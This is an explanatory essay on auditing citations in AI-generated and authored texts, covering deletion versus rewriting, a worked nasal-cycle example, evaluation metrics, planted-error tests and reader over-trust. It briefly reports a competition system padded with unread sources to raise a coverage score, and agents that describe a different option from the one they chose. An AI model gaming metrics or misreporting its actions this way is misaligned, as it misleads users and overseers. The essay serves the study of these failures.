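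The gain in precision also depends on how many of the citations were wrong at the start. Suppose a text has 100 citations and 90 are correct. At AtomCite's rates, an audit would act on nine or ten bad citations and lose about seven good claims. Qian and colleagues recommend that a person review deletions when the stakes are high, but for a reasonably well-cited text, this review seems necessary even at lower stakes.

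### Rewriting the claim to fit the source

The case for changing the text is stronger in medical systems, since a patient may act on a wrong sentence. SourceCheckup, published in *Nature Communications* in 2025, tested whether the sources cited by language models supported their medical statements. According to *When fluency outpaces provenance*, valid links did not guarantee fully supported answers, even from models that retrieved their sources. SourceCheckup's developers also tried editing unsupported statements to fit the sources.

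*Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* (Vladika, Domres and colleagues, 2026) gives detailed results for a similar approach. The system splits an answer into facts and retrieves seven passages from medical guidelines for each. A model labels each fact true or false, rewrites it if false, and repeats the check up to three times. The system then rewrites the whole answer using the corrected facts.

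Medical raters compared the answers before and after the system's rewrites. On 40 real cases from a hospital tumour board, 50% of the answers improved and 7.5% got worse. On three sets of simpler questions, between 8% and 20% improved and at most 8% got worse. The overall effect was clearly positive, but in the tumour-board cases, when the system wrongly labelled a correct fact as false, its rewrite turned the fact into an error 17% of the time. If an audit changes only citations, a wrong verdict loses a citation but leaves the original sentence there to check.

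Rewriting also keeps more of a text than deletion does. *Phantom Merge* (2026) deals with AI agents that choose one option and then describe another to the user. Replacing the wrong details with correct ones from the record preserved 59.3% of the original volume of claims, while deleting the flagged claims preserved 35.8%. Deletion left fewer errors in telecom, one of the areas tested, and was still needed where the record contained no correct detail.

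These systems repair answers that a model has just written, and the reader mainly wants the right answer. An audited report usually has an author who will sign it, so the auditor can put suggested wording in the log for the author to accept or reject.

### Four treatments of a claim with no source

When the search for a source fails, the auditor could do any of four things with the claim. Claim 6 shows how they differ.

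| Treatment | What the reader sees | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it uncited | People with a slow cycle catch fewer colds. | The failed search is invisible |
| Mark it | People with a slow cycle catch fewer colds [no source found]. | The text looks unfinished |
| Soften it | People with a slow cycle may catch fewer colds. | The new claim has no source either |
| Delete it | Nothing | The claim may have been true |

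A hedge does not cancel a claim, according to the marking rules in *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), which count "I don't know, but it usually depends on X" as a claim about X. Softening is popular because it seems modest, but a reader of the softened claim 6 will still conclude that a slow cycle might protect against colds, and the auditor has found nothing to suggest that.

Making a claim less specific works better than adding "may". In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) have a model rate its confidence in each of its claims. The model then writes a series of vaguer versions of each doubtful claim, and the system keeps the most specific one that passes a set level of confidence. For example, an exact date of birth might become a year. This method improved on deleting doubtful claims by up to 35.61% on a measure that combines the error rate with the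 amount of information kept.

This is a good way for a model to revise its own draft. It is less suited to an audit, because the change depends on the model's confidence rather than the result of a search. It also works only if a vaguer claim is still worth making. "The nasal cycle may have some effect on health" would be easier to defend than claim 6, but it would hardly be worth including.

Deletion produces the cleanest text and can produce very good scores. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, studied a method that deletes every claim whose score falls below a threshold. It chooses the threshold from test examples so that

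P(every remaining claim is factual) ≥ 1 − *α*,

where *α* is the error rate the user will accept. An empty answer satisfies this condition perfectly. Chen and colleagues found that strict settings did produce empty or uninformative answers, which the usual factuality measure still counts as correct. They therefore added measures of whether anything remains and whether it is enough to answer the question.

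The main argument for leaving a claim uncited is that a failed search does not disprove it. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had GPT-5-mini write encyclopedia articles from memory and compared the claims with Wikipedia's articles on the same subjects. Wikipedia supported 68.4% of the claims, refuted only 1.2%, and contained too little evidence to decide the remaining 30.5%. Some of the undecided claims are surely false, but an auditor who deleted them all would be treating a gap in one encyclopedia as proof of error. Later sentences may also depend on a claim, so deleting it could break the author's argument.

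The objection is that readers can't tell whether a claim is uncited because no source was found or because it doesn't need one. After the audit, claim 6 looks like common knowledge. Removing C makes the claim look less suspicious, because readers can no longer open the reference and see that C doesn't support it.

A log meets this objection only for people who read it, so the auditor should visibly mark such claims in the copy that goes back to the author. The author can then supply a source, reword the claim or cut it, and remove the mark. If the text goes straight to readers, the marks should stay, because an unsupported health claim that looks settled is worse than an ugly mark.

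### Contradicted claims

Leaving a contradicted claim uncited with a note that no source turned up would be misleading, because the auditor has found evidence against it. *Verifiable by Construction* gives contradiction priority over every other verdict, so a claim with one contradicted point counts as contradicted even if the source supports the rest. An audit should do the same and name the contradicted point in the log.

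The correction is still up to the author, who needs to see the claim next to the passage that conflicts with it.

If a search finds one source that supports the claim and another that contradicts it, a person should compare them before adding either to the text. Otherwise the audit will make a disputed claim look well supported.

### Making the changes

Once the auditor has chosen the actions, ordinary code should carry them out. *ReadingMachine* first had a language model rewrite a text to restore its missing citations, but the model inserted only about a third of them. Its developers suspected that models prefer smooth paragraphs to heavily cited ones. They then had the model list small changes, which a program applied.

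Junhyeok Lee's *citecheck* (2026), a tool for repairing reference lists that shares its name with the checker by Khajavi and colleagues, separates findings that need review from replacements that are safe to apply. It previews changes before editing a file and blocks ambiguous replacements. Lee hasn't tested it on a large set of references, but the separation is worth copying. An audit can keep or flag citations automatically, but additions, replacements and removals should wait for approval.

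### The nasal-cycle passage, before and after

The citations for claims 2 and 6 failed, so the auditor still has to search for replacements before removing them. The query "How often does the nasal cycle switch sides?" returns A again, which gives a figure of two hours. The query "Does the speed of the nasal cycle affect how often people catch colds?" returns articles about the cycle, but none of them mentions colds.

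This was the passage before the audit:

> (1) Airflow through the nose alternates between the nostrils [A]. (2) The sides switch about every 45 minutes [A]. (3) Richard Kayser described the cycle in 1895. (4) It continues during sleep [B]. (5) Most people never notice it. (6) People with a slow cycle catch fewer colds [C].

And this is the passage afterwards:

> (1) Airflow through the nose alternates between the nostrils [A]. (2) The sides switch about every 45 minutes. (3) Richard Kayser described the cycle in 1895 [D]. (4) It continues during sleep [E]. (5) Most people never notice it [A]. (6) People with a slow cycle catch fewer colds.

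The log explains the changes:

| Claim | Citation | Finding | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A → A | Supported: A gives an average time between switches | Keep |
| 2 | A → none | Contradicted: A gives about two hours, not 45 minutes | Remove; author to correct the claim |
| 3 | none → D | Supported: D credits Kayser with the discovery in 1895, but omits "Richard" | Add |
| 4 | B → E | B is fabricated; E states that the cycle is present during sleep | Repoint |
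| 5 | none → A | Supported: A reports that the cycle usually goes unnoticed; "never" is slightly stronger | Add |
| 6 | C → none | Unsupported: C does not mention colds, and the search found no other source | Remove; author to find a source or reconsider the claim |

In the author's copy, claim 2 is also marked "contradicted by A" and claim 6 is marked "no source found". The reference list loses B and C, which no longer appear in the text, and gains D and E.

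### How coverage alone rewards weak citations

Before the audit, one of the passage's four citations supported its claim. Now all four do, so precision has risen from 25% to 100%. Coverage has risen from one in six to four in six.

The share of claims with any citation is a cruder measure that doesn't show the improvement. Four of the six claims had a citation before the audit and four have one now, so the share is 67% both times. An auditor who left A and C in place and added the new sources would score 100%, but one contradicted claim and one unsupported claim would still look properly sourced.

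The competition entry in *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* was scored on the average of four measures. One of them, evidence coverage, rewarded articles for covering all the supplied documents. The system set aside documents that were empty or seemed irrelevant. These still counted towards coverage because the system listed them at the end of each article, in a sentence explaining that it had consulted them but could not access them.

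| Measure | Baseline | DS@GT ARC |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the professional article | 0.298 | 0.295 |
| Citation precision | 0.223 | 0.240 |
| Citation recall | 0.240 | 0.276 |
| Evidence coverage | 0.329 | 0.902 |
| Average | 0.272 | 0.428 |

The entry came third out of nine. Evidence coverage accounts for more than nine-tenths of its lead over the baseline, while agreement with the professional fact-checkers' articles did not improve. Some of the coverage was legitimate, since the system also gave the model at least one sentence from every usable document. But its developers say they added the list of unread sources to raise the score.

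## Testing an audit and finding the errors it misses

After the audit, the nasal-cycle passage has a citation precision of 100%. That figure is trustworthy only because the passage is made up and the right answer for each citation was known from the start. With a real text, calculating precision from the audit's own verdicts counts every bad citation the audit missed as a good one. A proper test needs citations whose status is established independently, either by planting errors or by having people label real citations.

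### Planting errors

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in recent preprints to test twelve AI systems that review papers. They made four copies of each of 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers. They left one copy unchanged and planted up to four errors in each of the others: one in a citation, one in the mathematics, one in the numbers and one of a general kind. The citation errors had three levels of severity: a subtle error misquoted a value by about its margin of error, a clear one credited a paper with the wrong method, and a blatant one reversed the cited paper's conclusion.

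This design would also work for a citation audit. Planting only a few errors per copy keeps the text realistic, the clean copy measures how often the system raises false alarms, and the severity levels show how small an error it can detect. In the nasal-cycle passage, a subtle error would be "It continues unchanged during sleep [E]". E states that the cycle is present during sleep, but not that it stays the same. A blatant error would be "It stops during sleep [E]".

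Most of the systems were poor at finding citation errors. Skepthical, which Zubeldia's team built, has to retrieve and read the cited papers. It did best on astrophysics papers, where it found 46.7% of the citation errors. No other system found more than 26.7%, although one found 91.1% of the numerical errors. On machine-learning papers, three systems that didn't have to retrieve anything found 58% to 60% of the citation errors, slightly more than Skepthical's 53.3%. Zubeldia and colleagues think the models had learned that literature better in training. An audit tested only on well-known papers may therefore do much worse on obscure ones. These systems were reviewing whole papers, so a dedicated citation audit would probably find more errors.

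### Why planted errors flatter an audit

Planted errors are often easier to find than natural ones. *sciwrite-lint* (2026) describes a program that checks manuscripts for faulty references. Its developers planted 68 errors, all of them citations or cross-references that pointed to nothing, and the program found 67. They then ran it on real papers and had a language model judge 379 of its findings. The model judged 14% to be real problems, 60% to be false alarms and the rest to be unclear. The test with planted errors had not revealed this high false-alarm rate. The developers have since added a better method for matching references, so the current rate may be lower.

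*Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) found a similar gap in detection for database queries. Checks that relied on a model judge stopped 70% to 90% of planted errors, but the full system stopped only 43.7% of the wrong answers that the model had produced by itself. Even the 70% to 90% overstates detection, because the system also stopped at least a third of the same answers before the errors were planted. If the researchers hadn't tested the unchanged answers, they would have credited the checks with detections unrelated to the planted errors.

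An audit's score also depends on the mix of errors in the test. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) reports a test with 100 planted errors, seven of which no system found. Omissions were the hardest kind to find. The test used equal numbers of each kind, and the paper suggests weighting the results by how often each kind occurs in real papers. Suppose an audit catches every fabricated citation but only half of the unsupported ones. It scores 75% on a test with equal numbers of both. If nine in ten of the bad citations in real texts are unsupported, it will catch only 55% of them.

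*To Err Is Human* (2025) tests a program that looks for mistakes in AI papers, using both natural and planted errors. Researchers examined all 316 mistakes that the program reported in 60 papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2% on natural errors. They also planted 90 mistakes, and the program found 60.0% of them. That detection rate covers only planted errors. To learn how many natural errors a checker misses, people have to examine the text it did not flag.

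### Labelling a blind sample

To find errors the audit missed, two people independently label a sample of citations from real audited texts without seeing the audit's verdicts. The sample must include citations that the audit passed, because the missed errors are among them. It should also come from the original text rather than the splitter's list of claims, which may be incomplete.

Suppose the audit flags *F* citations and passes *K*, and the labels show that a share *t* of the flagged ones and a share *m* of the passed ones are bad. The share of bad citations that the audit caught (its recall) is then

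recall = *tF* / (*tF* + *mK*).

*GANDR*, a legal system from the AtomCite team, was tested this way. One agent drafts an answer from retrieved legal passages, and a second checks each claim against its cited passage without seeing the first agent's reasoning. Two law-trained annotators labelled 148 claims, 37 from each of the audit's four verdicts, without knowing the verdicts. The 131 claims they agreed on became the answer key.

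Against that key, the audit flagged doubtful claims with a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.88. The recall is an upper bound, because the annotators saw only the claims the tool had extracted and could not notice any it had dropped. The annotators were also collaborators on the project, so outsiders might have judged differently.

The recall of 0.88 also depends on the equal quotas the researchers used to choose the sample. The published percentages correspond to 77 correct flags, 19 false alarms and 11 missed problems. The audit missed those 11 problems among only 35 claims that it passed, so nearly a third of the passed claims had something wrong with them. Most texts would have a larger share of passed claims. If an audit with the same error rates flagged 20 claims and passed 80, it would catch about 16 problems and miss about 25, for a recall of 39%. Thirty-five passed claims are too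 few for a precise estimate.

GANDR also shows that requiring a writer to satisfy an audit can make its answers worse. Normally the system accepts any draft with the right structure, whatever the audit finds. In this mode, 70.8% of its answers were "strictly" accurate, meaning that the conclusion was right and every citation led to a retrieved passage. Another version had to rewrite each draft, for up to three rounds, until the audit had verified 95% of its claims. Strict accuracy fell to 48.1%. Almost every draft went back for rewriting, and the answers got worse with each round. The audit wasn't accurate enough for that threshold, though its flags are still useful to a person who can dismiss the wrong ones.

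### When the answer key is wrong

Qian and colleagues found that the labels in a test can be unreliable. To test AtomCite on natural errors, they collected answers in which six models had cited pages of long documents. An automatic rule labelled a citation as an error if the claim contained the right answer but the cited page was not on a list of pages known to contain that answer. The rule labelled 2,468 citations as errors.

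Two annotators then reviewed the 914 cases in which at least one tested checker had disagreed with the label. They saw only the claim and an image of the cited page. In 450 cases, they agreed that the page did support the claim, presumably because the list of correct pages was incomplete. They disagreed with each other about another 109. Removing both groups left 1,909 errors.

Correcting the labels reversed a ranking. Under the original labels, a version of the checker that used only extracted text appeared to be better than AtomCite, which also uses the page image. With the corrected labels and a Gemini model, the text-only version caught 99.7% of the errors but wrongly flagged 43.8% of the good citations, while AtomCite caught 97.7% and wrongly flagged 5.5%. The text-only version had looked better because many of its false alarms matched mistakes in the original labels.

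Nobody had checked the other 1,554 labels, so the annotators examined a random 50 and found no mistakes. Qian and colleagues calculate that up to 7.3% of those labels, or more than 100, could still be wrong. Finding no errors in a random sample of *n* items rules out only error rates above roughly 3/*n*. To show that fewer than 1% of the passed citations are bad, an auditor would have to check about 300 of them and find no errors.

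### Three numbers to report together

The results should include citation precision, retention and the number of missed errors, because an audit can get a good score on any one of them by behaving badly. Suppose a text has 100 citations, of which 80 are good and 20 are bad:

| Audit | Citation precision afterwards | Retention | Bad citations missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | 80% | 100% | 20 of 20 |
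| Keeps only the ten safest citations | 100% | 12.5% | 0 of 20 |
| Removes 16 bad citations and 4 good ones | 95% | 95% | 4 of 20 |

The second audit removed 70 good citations, but someone who saw only the precision column would choose it. The counts matter too, because a recall of 80% is less reliable when it is based on five errors than on five hundred.

### Where an error escapes

The planted error "It continues unchanged during sleep [E]" could get through an audit at several points. The splitter might drop "unchanged" and leave a claim that E fully supports. If E is behind a paywall, the verdict is "undecided" and the citation stays in the text, as it does when a web link can't be classified. The log records that the citation wasn't checked, but the text doesn't show this.

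Even when the auditor can read E, the judge may accept partial support as full support. Every natural error that AtomCite missed was of this kind. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) examined leading models' mistakes and likewise found that the models often treated fragmentary evidence as meeting the whole requirement.

A citation can do real damage when it leaves out a condition stated in the source. *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a short 1980 letter reporting that addiction was rare among hospital patients who received narcotics and had no history of addiction. Other works have cited the letter more than 1,700 times, often as evidence that opioids are not addictive. A 2017 analysis found that fewer than 20% of the citations mentioned that the letter covered only hospital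 patients. An audit's judge could easily overlook such an omission too.

### Retracted and faulty sources

A source can fully support a claim and still be unreliable, for example because a journal has retracted it. Language models are poor at recognising retractions. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three models without web access the titles and abstracts of 161 widely discussed retracted articles. The models classified 82% to 88% of the articles as not retracted. When they did recognise a retraction, they often gave wrong reasons.

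Web access helps AI tools recognize retracted articles less than one might expect. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, 2026) tested nine free AI tools with questions about 15 retracted articles in the summer of 2025. When asked for an overview of the topic, each tool included the retracted article without a warning in 2 to 8 of the 15 cases. ChatGPT 5 did best over the full set of five questions, answering all five correctly for 8 articles. The three tools made specifically for research did not answer all five correctly for any article.

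*AI misuse of retracted literature* tested chatbots with 93 questions about stem-cell research. ChatGPT based 74 answers on retracted articles, Grok 3 based 53 on them and DeepSeek based one. ChatGPT was also the best at identifying the article behind each question, so DeepSeek's low number may reflect a failure to find the retracted articles rather than caution about using them.

An audit should therefore look up each source's retraction status instead of asking a model. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes a score based on records from Crossref and Retraction Watch, a database of retractions:

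*R* = 1 − (retracted sources cited as support without a warning) / (all citations that support claims).

A text loses no points for citing a retracted study to discuss its retraction. But a text with one retracted source among 50 citations still scores 0.98, even if its main conclusion depends on that source, so the log should list each retracted source.

Faulty papers that no journal has retracted are much harder to detect. Thelwall also asked the models whether published articles contained clear errors in their methods. One model, Gemma 3, flagged at least 97% of the articles in each of eight journals, which makes its warnings useless to an auditor.

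### Sources written by models, and one-sided selection

The source may itself have been written by a language model. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. Of the sources these chatbots cited, a detection program classified about 16% as AI-generated. Such programs make mistakes, and an AI-written page can be accurate. The danger for an audit is circular support. If a website had published an AI-written article with the same mistaken figure of 45 minutes for the nasal cycle, a web search could find it, and the audit would then mark claim 2 as supported.

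Models may even be more likely to cite such sources. In simulations reported in *RAG Collapse* (Druck and Smith, 2026), models cited articles generated from their own answers more often than other sources, even after the researchers controlled for quality. Druck and Smith work for a marketing firm and tested an artificial setting, so this is only weak evidence about ordinary searches. Still, an auditor should prefer a source that shows where its figure came from.

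An audit can judge every citation correctly and still miss one-sided selection. If an author cites three studies that found an effect and leaves out five that did not, all three citations are valid. Fang and colleagues describe such cherry-picking as a familiar problem, and an audit will find it only if it searches for contradicting sources. To test this, a tester can delete a sentence that cites a contrary study and check whether the audit finds the study again.

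### When checker and writer make the same mistakes

If the same model writes a text and checks its citations, a misunderstanding that produced a bad citation may also lead the checker to approve it. GANDR's two agents share a model, so its audit has this risk even though the checking agent can't see the writing agent's reasoning.

Using a different model reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same errors, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. Thelwall's three models, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, all failed to recognise the same 125 retractions, compared with about 98 expected if their errors had been independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that even two different kinds of automated judge made largely the same errors.

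Other evidence is more encouraging. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 on deep-research tasks overlapped by only 16.1% on average. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another developer's model found 56.7%. But this was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. The experiment was also small and limited to software material. A second developer's model is still a sensible judge, as long as nobody treats agreement between two models as independent confirmation.

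### Multiplying the stages

A rough calculation shows how losses at each stage add up. Suppose that 95% of the claims with a bad citation survive the splitting, which is an assumption. Let the auditor be able to read 57.6% of the sources, the share that *RefVerifier* could obtain in full, and let the judge catch 87.5% of the problems it sees, which is GANDR's recall before rounding. Then the audit catches

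0.95 × 0.576 × 0.875 = 0.48,

or about 48% of the errors.

This calculation is an illustration, not an estimate for any real audit. The figures come from different systems working on different material. Multiplying them assumes that the stages are independent, which they may well not be, since a complicated sentence is probably harder both to split and to judge. The calculation also leaves out fabricated citations, which an auditor can often identify without reading any sources, and sources that are themselves wrong.

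Lack of access to sources causes the largest loss here. If a person with a good library obtained every missing source, the result would rise to 0.95 × 0.875, or 83%. If the judge caught every problem but access stayed the same, the result would rise only to 55%.

### What human reviewers check

People can fill some of these gaps, but they don't check everything either. Fang and colleagues interviewed 12 researchers who review papers and surveyed 203 others, all authors at two large conferences, one on human-computer interaction and one on AI. Reviewers mostly checked citations selectively, and were more thorough with those for methods, comparisons, theory and closely related work than with those for background. Several interviewees considered checking citations less important than judging a paper's novelty. Fewer than 5% of the people invited completed the survey, and those who did may care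 more about citations than most.

The survey also found that reviewers would give AI more freedom with background citations than with citations for methods, theory or criticism of other work. This is a reasonable way to divide limited time, but a sentence such as "opioids are rarely addictive" could easily appear as background in a paper on another subject, where neither the author nor the reviewer has much reason to look it up.

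The main obstacles were lack of time (87.7% of respondents), difficulty finding the relevant statement in the source (63.1%) and restricted access to papers (40.4%). In an open question about what tools they wanted, the largest group (35.5%) asked for help finding the exact supporting passage. An audit log that quotes the passage would meet that need, even if its verdicts were poor.

In *GhostCite* (2026), 76.7% of 30 reviewers said they did not check references thoroughly, and 80.0% had never suspected a fabricated one. Relying on peer review to catch what an audit missed is therefore a considerable risk.

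### Does a clean audit make readers check less?

Many readers check few citations. In the user study in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), people using ChatGPT opened about 12% of the references and hovered over about 22%. They did both less often with the other chatbots, but were mostly satisfied with the answers.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on audits. In the study, 162 people judged whether AI-generated answers about three science articles were correct. About 70% of the answers were correct by design. One group had the full article, another had three relevant paragraphs, and the third had an explanation from "a different AI" that had supposedly checked the answer.

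| What participants saw | Answers accepted | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Full article | 71.5% | 45.8 seconds |
| Three relevant paragraphs | 64.7% | 33.0 seconds |
| AI explanation | 86.5% | 25.4 seconds |

People with the AI explanation were the fastest and missed the most wrong answers. Their overall accuracy was not significantly lower, because they also rejected fewer correct answers. But missed errors matter more than overall accuracy in an audit.

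The result may exaggerate the effect of a real audit. Irons and colleagues had instructed the model to justify each answer, so it often argued for wrong ones, whereas an audit's judge is supposed to look for problems. The participants were also members of the public with no stake in the articles. But readers can draw the same conclusion without an explanation. One person interviewed for *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) took a chatbot's high confidence to mean that it had already verified the answer, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that". In the paper's experiment with 5,151 people, confidence labels and sources had only small effects on how people rated an answer, and these effects disappeared once people learned whether it was correct.

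In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), 22 people used an automatic fact-checker on articles about data. Nine ran the checker first and then confirmed its verdicts by hand, and one gave up on it after a single wrong verdict. Participants less comfortable with data were more willing to let the tool decide, so the readers most likely to rely on an audit that reports no errors may also be the least able to notice its mistakes. An audit can make checking easier for these readers by showing the source passage before the verdict, and by listing the citations it could not check next to those it passed.
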